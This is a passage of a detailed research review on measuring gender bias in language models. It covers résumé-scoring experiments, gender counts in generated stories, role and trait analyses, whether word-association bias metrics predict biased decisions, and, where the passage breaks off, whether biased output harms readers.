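These experiments can identify a cause because they are tightly controlled, but most leave out the people who use the models. An applicant who edits a CV written by a chatbot may delete the line about being a friendly colleague. A chatbot may also have information about a user's gender from earlier conversations, even if the current prompt doesn't mention it. The PNAS study used English prompts and the United States labour market, and did not follow any real applications. *Algorithmic Bias and the Effects of Gender-Blind Wage Suggestions* (2025), a registered field experiment on a job platform, shows how researchers can study pay suggestions among users.

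Human reviewers may add their own bias. *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) describes an experiment in which two groups reviewed the same résumé, one under the name Emily and the other under James. Both groups knew the applicant had used AI. Emily's reviewers were 22% more likely than James's to question her trustworthiness and twice as likely to question her competence. One reviewer doubted Emily's skills because she had not written the résumé herself, while another said James had just needed some help. A model that wrote identical résumés for men and women would pass a swapped-gender test, but employers could still reject a woman for using it.

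Reviewers could also correct a model's bias if they noticed it. A recruiter who reads every CV might ignore the model's scores, but one who sees only the shortlist cannot reinstate a candidate the model has rejected. An experiment on the whole process would have to vary the applicant's gender and record the recruiter's final decision with and without the model's score.

A prompt that gives no gender provides a baseline for the comparison. Without one, if Emily scores 70 and James 75, the model might have lowered her score, raised his or done both. When *FAIRE* changed the names on human-resources résumés, GPT-4o-mini's scores fell by 0.52 for men and 0.34 for women compared with the originals. Comparing only the men's and women's scores would have shown a 0.18 advantage for women, but not that both had lost points.

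Most people who ask a chatbot about physics or engineering probably don't mention gender. If a student asks for a story about an engineer, the request contains no "he" or "she" for a researcher to swap, and the model has to supply the gender.

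## Counts of gender in freely generated text

When a prompt asks for a story about an engineer without giving a gender, the model either assigns one or leaves it unstated. Researchers send the same request hundreds or thousands of times, each in a new conversation so that earlier stories can't affect later ones, and count the men and women who appear. Some also compare how the text describes them. This design cannot show that gender caused a difference in treatment, as the résumé experiments could, because the prompt doesn't state a gender. It does show what people are likely to read after an ordinary request, and a result such as "eight out of ten engineers were men" is easy to understand.

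### Deciding which characters are women

A program usually does the counting, and researchers have to give it a rule for recognising gender. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to write the opening of a story about someone in each of 106 occupations and to include the main character's full name. They inferred gender from the name because they considered pronouns less reliable. A story can contain several people called "she", and a first-person narrator may never be called "he" or "she". Their program agreed with hand labels in 98.8% of 3,000 stories. It treated a name as neutral only if the estimated probability of either gender was between 49% and 51%, so a name with a 55% probability of belonging to a woman would still count as a woman's.

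van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, avoided guessing by asking for a profile with a separate field for gender. This removes coding errors, but it also forces the model to state a gender that it might have left out of a story, and may draw its attention to demographics.

Studies also differ in how they classify characters called "they". One might record such an engineer as non-binary, and another as having no stated gender. The choice of denominator can matter even more. Suppose 100 stories contain 30 male engineers, 10 female engineers and 60 whose gender is never stated. A study could report that women are 10% of all the engineers or 25% of those whose gender is stated.

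### Animals in children's stories

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, counted genders in stories about talking animals. They chose animals partly because they suspected that developers had trained their models to avoid stereotypes about doctors and flight attendants but not about animals such as bears. They prompted each model to continue, in up to three sentences, a line such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". They used seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit), four settings (farm, kitchen, river and store) and up to three temperatures. Six models produced 23,800 stories, with 50 runs of each combination.

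The human answers used for comparison came from 1,327 people who had completed almost the same line for The Pudding (2025), a data journalism site. The last column below is calculated from the other columns and the paper's counts.

| | No gender given | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
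| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

A female animal appeared in 513 stories and a male one in 9,673. More than half of the female animals were cats. Temperature and setting made little difference. Stories set in the kitchen had slightly fewer female characters than those set at the river, although the researchers had expected the kitchen to attract them.

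The true number of female animals may be even lower. The researchers used a program to identify the pronouns that referred to each animal, then checked 200 of its labels by hand, 50 from each category. All the "male" labels in the sample were correct, but only 80% of the "female" ones were. If that rate held for all 513 animals labeled female, about 410 of them would actually be female.

Finkley and colleagues write that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female character, but they compare model stories from all four settings with a survey that used only the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so the fairer figure is about five times. The models also wrote about a fifth fewer male animals than people did, with males making up 31.6% of the animals in the river stories. The survey is also limited because its respondents were volunteers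 whom The Pudding reached through social media and email.

The paper mainly argues that neutral language hides the bias and may worsen it. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, but adds that researchers can only "poke at them from the outside". The results for cats and birds fit this explanation. Both lean slightly female in popular children's books, and the models left 82% of cats and 96% of birds without a gender.

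However, neutrality can't explain why the models' animals are so often male. In the river stories, the models gave dogs a gender more often than people did (64% of the time, compared with 57%). Yet across all settings they made only 19 of 3,400 dogs female (0.6%), compared with 12.7% for people. OLMo, the most neutral model, also came closest to the human balance of male and female characters.

The results also don't transfer easily to scientists. Nearly all the neutral pronouns in these stories were "it", which is ordinary English for a pig but not for an engineer.

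### Engineers, chemists and truck drivers

Stories about people at work show almost the reverse. In the study by Chen and colleagues, women outnumbered men in the output of all ten models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Women were the main characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 of the 106 occupations, while men reached that share in only five.

An older model, GPT-2 XL, made 82% of its main characters men. Chen and colleagues think alignment training explains the change. This is plausible, but GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training data, so the comparison does not show that alignment training is the cause.

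The extra women did not remove the stereotype. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of men in the stories and compared this order with two others, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of occupations in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For GPT-4o, τ was 0.57 against people's ratings of how male each job seems. If there were no ties, about 78% of pairs of jobs would be in the same order in both rankings. GPT-4o wrote mostly about women, but its ranking of jobs still largely followed the stereotype.

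Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models follow people's perceptions more closely than the real workforce. This was true of all ten models, but the differences were small, with τ 0.03 to 0.12 lower for the workforce. The ratings also overlap with the workforce figures, since people know roughly who does which job.

van der Linden and colleagues had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations, and compared them with US labour statistics for 2023. Gemini 2.5 made 78% of its engineers and 85% of its software developers women, while the real shares were 15% and 20%. Three of the four models also made most chemists women, although women held 36% of those jobs. Men were most overrepresented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. This looks less like a stereotype about STEM than one that separates professional work from manual work.

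The profiles the models wrote also varied much less in gender than the workforce does. In the typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium had the same gender, as did 99% of those from GPT-4. As with the résumé scores, an average across occupations can hide such patterns.

### Is 30% too few or too many?

Suppose that a model makes 30% of its engineers women. Whether this is biased depends on the reference point.

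| Reference point | Women among engineers | Verdict on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 50% | 20 points too low |
| US workforce, 2023 | 15% | 15 points too high |
| Human writing with few women engineers (invented figure) | 10% | 20 points too high |
| Human writing with more women engineers (invented figure) | 40% | 10 points too low |

Calculating the sampling error can't settle the matter. If the 30% came from 100 stories, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, which rules out both 15% and 50% as the model's long-run share.

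The case for equal numbers of women and men is strongest in fiction. An invented engineer has no real gender to get wrong, and a child who asks for ten stories about engineers might reasonably expect several of the engineers to be women. But if a company asked for profiles of typical engineers to decide which sizes of safety boots to stock, equal numbers would mislead it.

Workforce figures suit that company better, but they vary by country, year and job title. For example, a 30% share of women is high for US engineers and low for US chemists. van der Linden and colleagues use the statistics as a description, not a goal, because matching them can make an existing inequality look natural. A model that matched them would keep writing stories in which about six out of seven engineers are men.

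Comparing a model's output with human writing shows whether the model has added to the bias it learned. The ideal comparison is with its own training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) did this for images, comparing the share of women in generated images of an occupation with the share in training images whose captions matched that occupation. Companies rarely publish their chatbots' training text, so other researchers have to choose a substitute.

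Nobody seems to have a good count of what share of the engineers in English-language writing are women, so the last two figures in the table are invented. The share would also vary by source. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) examined images of four occupations and found that Twitter and Wikipedia showed a smaller share of women than the workforce in all four. The New York Times website also generally showed a smaller share, except among civil engineers.

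Some researchers use more than one standard. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) measured how far models' outputs were from the gender split of the US workforce and from an equal split, and treated either as a possible definition of fairness. A survey, *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024), counts a model as fair if its output closely matches whichever reference distribution the researcher set beforehand. Publishing the raw share lets readers apply their own standard.

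The models' stories include too few female animals, whichever of these standards is used. Only 5% of the gendered animals in the stories were female, compared with a quarter in the survey. ScienceAlert reports that male animals appear twice as often as female ones in 300 popular children's books, which makes about a third of the gendered animals female. Among real dogs and rabbits, about half are female.

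### Sentences without stereotyped words

The 30% figure alone can't distinguish a gender-STEM stereotype from a general preference for male characters. This distinction also mattered in the hiring experiments.

*Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (Catarina Belém, AIhub, 2024) describes an audit of 28 models that used sentences with no obvious stereotype. Belém and colleagues kept only sentences that work equally well with "he" or "she" and whose words have little association with either pronoun in the training data, then compared how likely each model was to produce the two versions. Most of the models strongly preferred "he" in "The flight cancellation affected him" and "We appreciate that he's here", but preferred "she" in a sentence about planning adventurous vacations every year. All 28 models showed gender preferences on all five sets of sentences, and the preferences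 leaned systematically male on two.

Removing stereotyped words from a prompt or from the training text would probably not make a model's characters evenly male and female. The result shows that these words are not the only cause of the imbalance, though they may still contribute to it. Word combinations may also matter. For example, "adventurous" and "vacations" could each be neutral while the phrase is more common in writing about women. The study's filter checked words one at a time, so it could miss such combinations.

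Context unrelated to a character can also change the gender a model gives that character. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, had models choose pronouns with and without a little uninformative text around the task. The added text caused large shifts in the models' choices, and the correlation with cultural stereotypes weakened or disappeared. The gender of a pronoun that referred to someone else affected the choice, though it should have been irrelevant.

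A simple control would help to separate the effect of the occupation from a general preference. A researcher could ask for stories about an engineer and about a person waiting for a bus, then calculate

occupation effect = share of men among engineers − share of men among people at the bus stop

If the share of men were 70% with the word "engineer" and 68% without it, the word would account for only two percentage points. If the shares were 40% and 20%, most of the engineers would be women, but the word would still have made a man twice as likely. The test would need several wordings of each request, since Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that one pair of prompts could be misleading.

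### The roles that women play

Counting characters also doesn't show what they do in the story. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues examined this in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, using 500,000 outputs collected between August and November 2023. The five models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) are now mainly of historical interest, but few studies have used as many stories or such ordinary requests.

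The researchers asked for stories of up to 100 words about Americans at school, at work and in relationships. Each of the 50 scenarios had two versions. One might ask for a student who excels in science, and the other for a star student who mentors a struggling one. The researchers trained a language model to identify names, pronouns, titles and words such as "mother", which it did with about 98% precision.

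By number alone, women did well. Their share of characters was about 1.07 times their share of the US population. To see who had the higher status, the researchers calculated a subordination ratio:

R = share of the group among subordinate characters / share of the group among dominant characters

If women were 45% of the struggling students and 60% of the star students, R would be 0.75 (45/60). A value below 1 means that the group appears more often in the dominant role. R for women was generally below 1 in school stories, even in mathematics, and above 1 in workplace stories, where the same models more often made women the subordinate characters. Counting only star students would have missed this and suggested that the gender-STEM stereotype had gone.

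The result for women as a group also hides large differences between them. In the school stories, "Sarah" appeared 10,925 times as the star and 5,939 times as the struggling student, while "Maria" appeared 364 times as the star and 13,580 times as the struggling student. The abstract's claim that models are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to omit or subordinate minority characters is based on contrasts like this, not on the gap between women and men. Ratios also become very large when a name rarely appears in one role. "Juan" has a ratio of 184 because the name appeared 2,213 times in one role and 12 times in the other.

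### Finding traits without a list

Descriptions can stay stereotyped even when women are well represented. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) found that women outnumbered men in generated biographies and profiles, but the wording still differed by gender. They had three models write about each occupation with and without a stated gender. When no gender was stated, they counted a text as about a woman if female pronouns and titles outnumbered other pronouns and titles. The words that distinguished women in these texts tended to resemble those the models used when asked to write about a woman. Mickel and colleagues identify some of these words, such as "compassionate" and "empathetic", as stereotypes.

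Many earlier tests began with a fixed list of traits, so they could find only stereotypes that someone had already thought of. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (Pan, Raj and Zhu, 2026) instead takes the traits from the stories that models write. Its prompts name the characters, for example "John" at a school, so the method measures how models describe men and women, not how often each appears.

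A second language model reads each story and lists the main traits of each character. It splits compound descriptions, so that "conversational and laid-back" becomes two traits, and another program merges phrases with nearly the same meaning. For each type of location, the researchers then score how distinctive a trait is:

S = (stories about the group with the trait − stories about the comparison group with the trait) / stories about the group

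Suppose "anxious" describes 180 of 1,000 women and 110 of 1,000 men. The score for women is 0.07. A chi-squared test, which checks whether two proportions differ by more than chance would explain, gives p < 0.001. The framework keeps any trait with a score above zero and a p-value below 0.05. A language model then removes traits that are true by definition, such as "female".

With more than two groups, the formula uses the comparison group in which the trait is rarest. A trait can then count as distinctive of several racial groups at once, but this problem doesn't arise when the only groups are women and men.

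In stories by Llama 3.2 3B with one man and one woman, the framework found 277 associations for women and 167 for men. In legal and policy settings, "nervous" was distinctive of women in these stories, but women who appeared alone were "determined". Prompting the model for difficulties and conflict raised the totals to 524 and 329, so the number of associations depends partly on the prompt.

Some of these associations are probably due to chance, because so many traits were tested at the 5% threshold. Hand checks of the method were encouraging, with 93% of the extracted traits correct, but they covered only 50 stories.

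Deciding which of the traits are harmful is also difficult. "Determined" is a compliment, but it could also imply that a woman needs unusual persistence to work in law. The framework can find such a word without anyone predicting it, but people still have to read the stories to decide what it implies.

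## Whether different bias measures agree

Testing how a model scores thousands of CVs takes more time and money than asking it to sort a list of words. The word association test could replace the CV experiment if models with stronger gender associations also scored men's and women's CVs less equally. Researchers have been checking whether such measures agree since at least 2020. Most compare an intrinsic measure, such as WEAT, with an extrinsic one, such as the gender gap in how well a system classifies biographies.

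### How a correlation can mislead

The usual method is to score several models on both measures and calculate the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x and y are a model's two scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models. Here are invented scores for five models.

| Model | Association score | Gap between men's and women's CV scores |
|---|---|---|
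| A | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 3 |
| E | 0.9 | 8 |

A researcher who tested only models A to D would find a correlation of exactly 0 and might conclude that the association test predicts nothing. Adding model E raises the correlation to 0.88. The first result could mislead because models A to D may be too similar to reveal a real relationship, and the second because E may be an old model that does badly on both tests for unrelated reasons. Settling the question would require testing more models with scores between 0.4 and 0.9.

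Five models are also too few for most correlations to be statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, a correlation among five models has to exceed about 0.88, compared with 0.71 for eight models and 0.46 for 19.

Researchers can also get a range of scores by making versions of one model with more or less bias. These versions differ in little else, so a correlation between associations and behaviour across them is better evidence that the associations affect the behaviour.

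### Embeddings with more and less bias

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made versions of English and Spanish word embeddings using the word2vec and fastText algorithms. To reduce gender bias, they removed some stereotypical sentences from the training text or adjusted the finished vectors to move words like "she" and "housekeeper" apart. Doing the reverse increased the bias. They scored the English embeddings with WEAT's career, maths and science word lists, and the Spanish ones with lists they adapted or wrote themselves.

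They then built two applications on top of the embeddings. The first worked out whom a pronoun refers to. They tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The application's bias score was how much better it did when the pronoun fit the stereotype for the job. The second detected hate speech, and its bias score was the difference in performance between posts aimed at men and posts aimed at women.

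Across hundreds of trained models, no relationship held in every condition. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the WinoBias results for word2vec but none for fastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall correlation. In the results for how much of the hate speech the system caught, however, the correlation was moderately positive when Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had adjusted the vectors and moderately negative when they had changed the training text. There was no overall positive correlation for Spanish. The researchers advised developers to test applications directly.

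Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that most of these comparisons paired measures of different biases. WEAT's maths list concerns school subjects, while WinoBias concerns jobs, and a system could link algebra with men without linking physicians with men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had considered the two tests about as closely matched as they could be, since both use words about careers.

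Katô and Miyao took new word lists for WEAT from the extrinsic datasets. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female jobs, plus the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". The correlations with WinoBias were then moderate to high, but those with hate speech detection remained weak or absent. So mismatched topics explain some, but not all, of the earlier failure. By the same reasoning, researchers should test a score for "physics" and "poetry" against decisions about those subjects, such as advice on degrees, before concluding that it is useless.

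*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) also found that a shared topic can affect whether measures agree. The study covered 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. A model's score on each measure was the variance of its results across groups, so a model biased against women would score the same as one equally biased against men. The table shows how an embedding test's gender scores correlated with four extrinsic measures, first when the test used its original pleasant and unpleasant words and then when it used toxic and non-toxic words.

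| Extrinsic measure | Pleasant and unpleasant words | Toxic and non-toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in detecting toxic comments | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Errors in detecting hate speech | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | −0.46 |

The rise from 0.21 to 0.91 is large, even though only 12 of the models were suitable for generating text. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.91 figure runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. But the same change of words made little difference to the two detection tasks, which also concern abusive language. Extrinsic measures can also be unstable. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1, the share of its sentences with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

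### The effect of further training

Developers often adapt a general model to one task by training it further on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether a general model's biases survive this step. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, with the pronouns removed.

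The researchers compared 28 occupations rather than many models. Where RoBERTa had associated an occupation more with "she" before fine-tuning, the classifier tended to do relatively better on women's biographies (r = 0.43), which suggests that bias passes from the general model to the task. But the classifier's gender gaps hardly changed when the researchers debiased RoBERTa beforehand, added noise to its word vectors or replaced its learned weights with random ones. The classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one, however much debiasing they applied.

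The biographies explained most of the correlation. In a regression, a 10% rise in the prevalence of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's success on women relative to men. A reduction in RoBERTa's own bias as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. RoBERTa's original training text and the biographies probably share many patterns about who does which job, so the two scores could correlate even if neither affected the other.

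In such a case, an intrinsic score could still be useful for predicting bias, but a developer could not reduce the bias just by lowering the score.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more hopeful result from four tasks, including predicting occupations. Models that were first trained to reduce bias kept some of the benefit after fine-tuning on a new task. Steed and colleagues consider their own results broadly consistent with this, because they also found that later training can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier.

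These experiments are a poor guide to what happens when an employer prompts a chatbot to score CVs without fine-tuning it first. The associations and the scores then come from the same model, which removes one reason for them to differ, although the prompts used to measure the associations still differ from those used to score CVs.

### Changing the templates or the test data

Intrinsic measures can also disagree with one another. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) ran an embedding test with sentence templates that were supposed to add no meaning, such as "This is the ___" and "The ___ is a person". They used each template to score 20 random sets of occupations. If the templates added no meaning, they should have ranked the sets in much the same order, but scores from some pairs of templates were weakly or negatively correlated. Even "There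 is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slightly negative correlation. However, random sets from the same list may differ little in bias, which could have weakened the correlations.

Delobelle and colleagues also compared several intrinsic measures with gender gaps in classifying biographies. Some were strongly related to the gaps, while others, including CrowS-Pairs, were more weakly related. The comparison used only five models, so it is weak evidence about which intrinsic measure is best.

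The choice of test data can even reverse a correlation. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) tested the same occupation classifier on three versions of a set of biographies. For each occupation, they calculated the gap in precision between women and men and compared it with the share of women in the training data. Precision for nurses, for example, is the share of people labelled as nurses who are nurses. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, −0.80 when they balanced the numbers of women and men by repeating biographies, and −0.89 when they balanced them by removing biographies.

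An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a test set has 90 female nurses, 10 male nurses, and 1,000 women and 1,000 men in other jobs. The classifier finds 81 of the female nurses and 8 of the male ones, and wrongly labels 20 other women and 5 other men as nurses. Its precision is 81/101, or 80%, for women and 8/13, or 62%, for men. If the researchers balance the test set by keeping only 10 female nurses, of whom the classifier finds 9, precision for women falls to 9/29, or 31%. The gap reverses even though the classifier labels each person as before. The gap in the share of real nurses found does not change, and in the actual study the correlation for that measure barely changed, from 0.78 on the original test set to 0.75 on the balanced ones.

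Orgad and Belinkov also examined an intrinsic measure of how easily a program can recover gender from a model's internal vectors. When they calculated it on WinoBias sentences instead of biographies, its correlation with the model's bias in classifying biographies almost disappeared (r² = 0.025).

### Short tests and realistic tasks

All these studies used models that are now old, and most of their tasks involved classification rather than writing. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the model with the least bias on a short test also shows the least bias in ordinary writing tasks, which is closer to what a chatbot's developer would want to know.

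The tests used 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. In one short test, the model had to identify whom "he" or "she" referred to in each of 3,160 WinoBias sentences. Another compared the probabilities the model gave to male and female words after a fragment such as "accountant is".

For the realistic tasks, the researchers asked the models for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, short profiles of workers who use an AI product, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task. The researchers discarded texts without gendered pronouns. They counted a remaining text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and as female otherwise.

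They calculated three metrics, each an average over occupations:

- Stereotype: the share of texts that match the job's majority gender, minus the share that do not.
- Neutrality: the size of the difference between the male and female shares, ignoring its direction.
- Skew: the male share minus the female share.

For the short tests, they used probabilities instead of shares. They calculated the stereotype metric from WinoBias and the other two metrics from the sentence fragments. These metrics can give very different results for the same writing, as two hypothetical models illustrate.

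| | Men among engineers | Men among nurses | Stereotype | Neutrality | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Model B writes mostly about women whatever the job, so it has no stereotype by this definition, but it is further from an equal split between women and men. The researchers therefore compared short and realistic tests separately for each metric.

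They tested three sizes of Llama 2 Chat and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama models, the middle size, 13B, had the least bias on all three short tests.

| Metric | Realistic tasks in which Llama 2 13B was also the least biased |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | English exercises |
| Skew | Bedtime stories |
| Stereotype | None |

The short tests picked the right model in two of nine comparisons, and random guessing among three models would be right in about three. The Flan-PaLM results were broadly similar. The realistic tasks also disagreed with one another, so a developer who had checked the bedtime stories for bias would still know little about bias in the English exercises.

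Random variation between texts is probably not the main cause. With 30 texts for each of 40 occupations, the standard error of the skew score is at most about 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. The small number of models is a bigger limitation. Two matches in nine comparisons would be compatible with a short test that picks the right model up to 60% of the time, even if the comparisons were independent. They are not, because all three metrics are calculated from the same texts. The study gives good reason not to choose a model by a short test alone, but it can't show that the two kinds of test are unrelated. Lum and colleagues note that they wrote the "realistic" prompts themselves and did not base them on a systematic review of what users type.

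### Strong associations without unequal decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested more recent models and found a clearer separation between associations and decisions, though it studied social class instead of gender. It used eight models and Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and some common. In the association test, each model saw a surname and divided 100 probability points among universities or types of school of different status. In the decision test, it scored profiles for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared with both kinds of surname, and the evidence in it stayed the same.

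In the association test, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the high-status options 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave them 54 more. But the surname changed the average decision score by 0.01 points in Gemini and 0.05 in Claude. In five of the eight models, including these two, the effect on decisions was small enough to count as practically zero by a standard Abdullah X set in advance. An auditor who relied on the association test would have wrongly flagged both models.

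Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effects was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.59 to 0.79. The sign is also uncertain, because the models used the scoring scale differently and recalculating the correlation from the paper's standardised decision effects gives −0.19. Nearly all the decision effects were close to zero, so there was little variation for an association score to predict, as with models A to D in the invented example.

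The main prompts told the models how to weigh each kind of evidence, which may also have left little room for bias in the decisions. But when Abdullah X removed the weighting instructions, no model showed an advantage for elite surnames that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The résumé experiments found gender gaps that varied between occupations, so there may be more variation for an association score to predict.

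### Do the negative results apply to word networks?

Abramski and colleagues argue that the negative studies don't settle the question for word association networks, because those studies tested only measures based on a model's internal representations, whereas a network is built from the model's answers. Bommasani and Liang did find a difference between the two in GPT-2, whose internal vectors exaggerated biases in its training text while its generated text did not.

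The argument fits the two studies of word embeddings well but the others less well. Cao and colleagues tested measures based on the probabilities of words in sentences, as well as the embedding test. In a second experiment, on toxic comments, Steed and colleagues had RoBERTa fill in a blank in sentences about people of different identities, then scored the sentiment of its 20 most likely words. This is close to collecting free associations. The scores correlated at 0.59 with the finished classifier's bias, but the data used for fine-tuning again had a larger effect than the general model.

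Lum and colleagues also question the distinction between reading probabilities and counting answers. If a model gives "he" a 70% probability as the next word, about 700 of 1,000 sampled answers will say "he", provided the temperature leaves the probabilities unchanged. Counting answers would therefore give nearly the same number as reading the probability directly. By this reasoning, their sentence-fragment test would have predicted the bedtime stories no better if they had counted answers. Abdullah X did use answers and still found no reliable relationship.

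However, none of these studies built a network. A network score combines answers to thousands of cues, including indirect links, so it could average out the quirks of individual prompts that make short tests unstable. That is a good reason to test the method, but it isn't evidence that the score predicts anything.

Abramski and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues as evidence that a model's associations are linked to its decisions. That evidence came from GPT-4 alone, with both tasks in one prompt. In their 2023 survey, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of only a weak connection, in classifiers. The survey covered tests that used prompts or templates, so the lack of evidence applies to tests of a model's answers as well as tests of its internal vectors.

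The network paper doesn't compare its scores with any decision task. With only three models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant, and two random rankings of three models match one time in six. Abramski and colleagues acknowledge both the small sample and the uncertain link to real behaviour, and recommend combining free associations with measures of decisions in future work.

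### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether network scores predict unequal treatment in STEM, researchers would need many more models. The number required for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* at the 5% level is roughly

n = (2.8 / arctanh r)² + 3

which gives 29 models for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for one of 0.3. Three sizes of the same Llama model shouldn't count as three independent cases, since they share most of their training. Collecting the associations would also be expensive. The existing networks used over 12,000 cues with 100 repetitions each, so 30 models would need about 37 million prompts. The researchers could first check on one model whether a smaller network gives similar scores.

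The measures being compared should cover matching topics, as Katô and Miyao's results suggest. Researchers could compare a network score for science and arts words with the gender gap in advice about physics and literature degrees, and the gap in CV scores for engineers and librarians. Each task should run in a separate conversation so that a model's word associations can't directly influence its decisions.

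The researchers would also have to measure everything twice, because unreliable scores hide real relationships:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the network test had a test-retest reliability of 0.6 and the CV test had one of 0.7, their scores would correlate at only about 0.65 even if the underlying quantities they measure were perfectly correlated. Without those reliability figures, nobody could tell whether a low correlation meant that the quantities were weakly related or that the measurements were noisy.

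The comparison should also include a simpler test. If counting how often a model answers "man" to "engineer" predicted the CV gap as well as spreading activation did, the network would add work without improving accuracy. The researchers could also take a few models with public weights, train versions with stronger and weaker associations between men and science, and repeat the CV test on each. If the associations changed but the CV scores didn't, the network might still help to identify risky models, but developers could not expect to make hiring fairer by lowering the network's bias score.

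## Whether biased outputs harm readers and students

A count of fictional engineers or a gap between CV scores describes what a model produced. To claim that the output harmed a student, a researcher also has to show that people read it and that reading it changed something. For one possible harm, the chain looks like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| The model holds an association | It links engineering with men |
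| The association appears in text that people request | Its careers advice calls engineers "he" |
| People read enough of that text | A girl asks it about jobs every week for a year |
| Beliefs or feelings change | She comes to think that engineering is not for her |
| A choice or outcome changes | She drops physics |

Association tests support the top row, and counts of generated text give mixed support to the second, since several recent models write most of their fictional engineers as women. There is much less evidence about how much stereotyped text people read. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, cite a survey in which the share of students using AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 92% in 2025. That share doesn't measure how much stereotyped text students read, since a student who only asks a chatbot to fix code may never see it describe a fictional engineer.

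An effect usually shrinks as it passes along a chain. If the text affects choices only by changing beliefs, then

effect on choices = effect of the text on beliefs × effect of beliefs on choices

Suppose a year of stereotyped text lowers girls' confidence in physics by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of confidence changes their inclination to study physics by 0.1 standard deviations. Their inclination would then fall by 0.02 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. If inclination follows a bell curve and 20% of girls would otherwise have chosen physics, about 19.4% would choose it after the change, or about 5,600 fewer in a million. So an experiment on a few hundred people can't rule out harm to a population. Finding that the text changed girls' beliefs wouldn't establish this harm either,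 because the effect on their choices could still be zero.

### Copying an AI system's mistakes

People can keep making an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked participants to diagnose a made-up disease from pictures of tissue, each a grid of dark and light cells. The correct diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Some participants also saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. It was correct for most pictures, but always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light.

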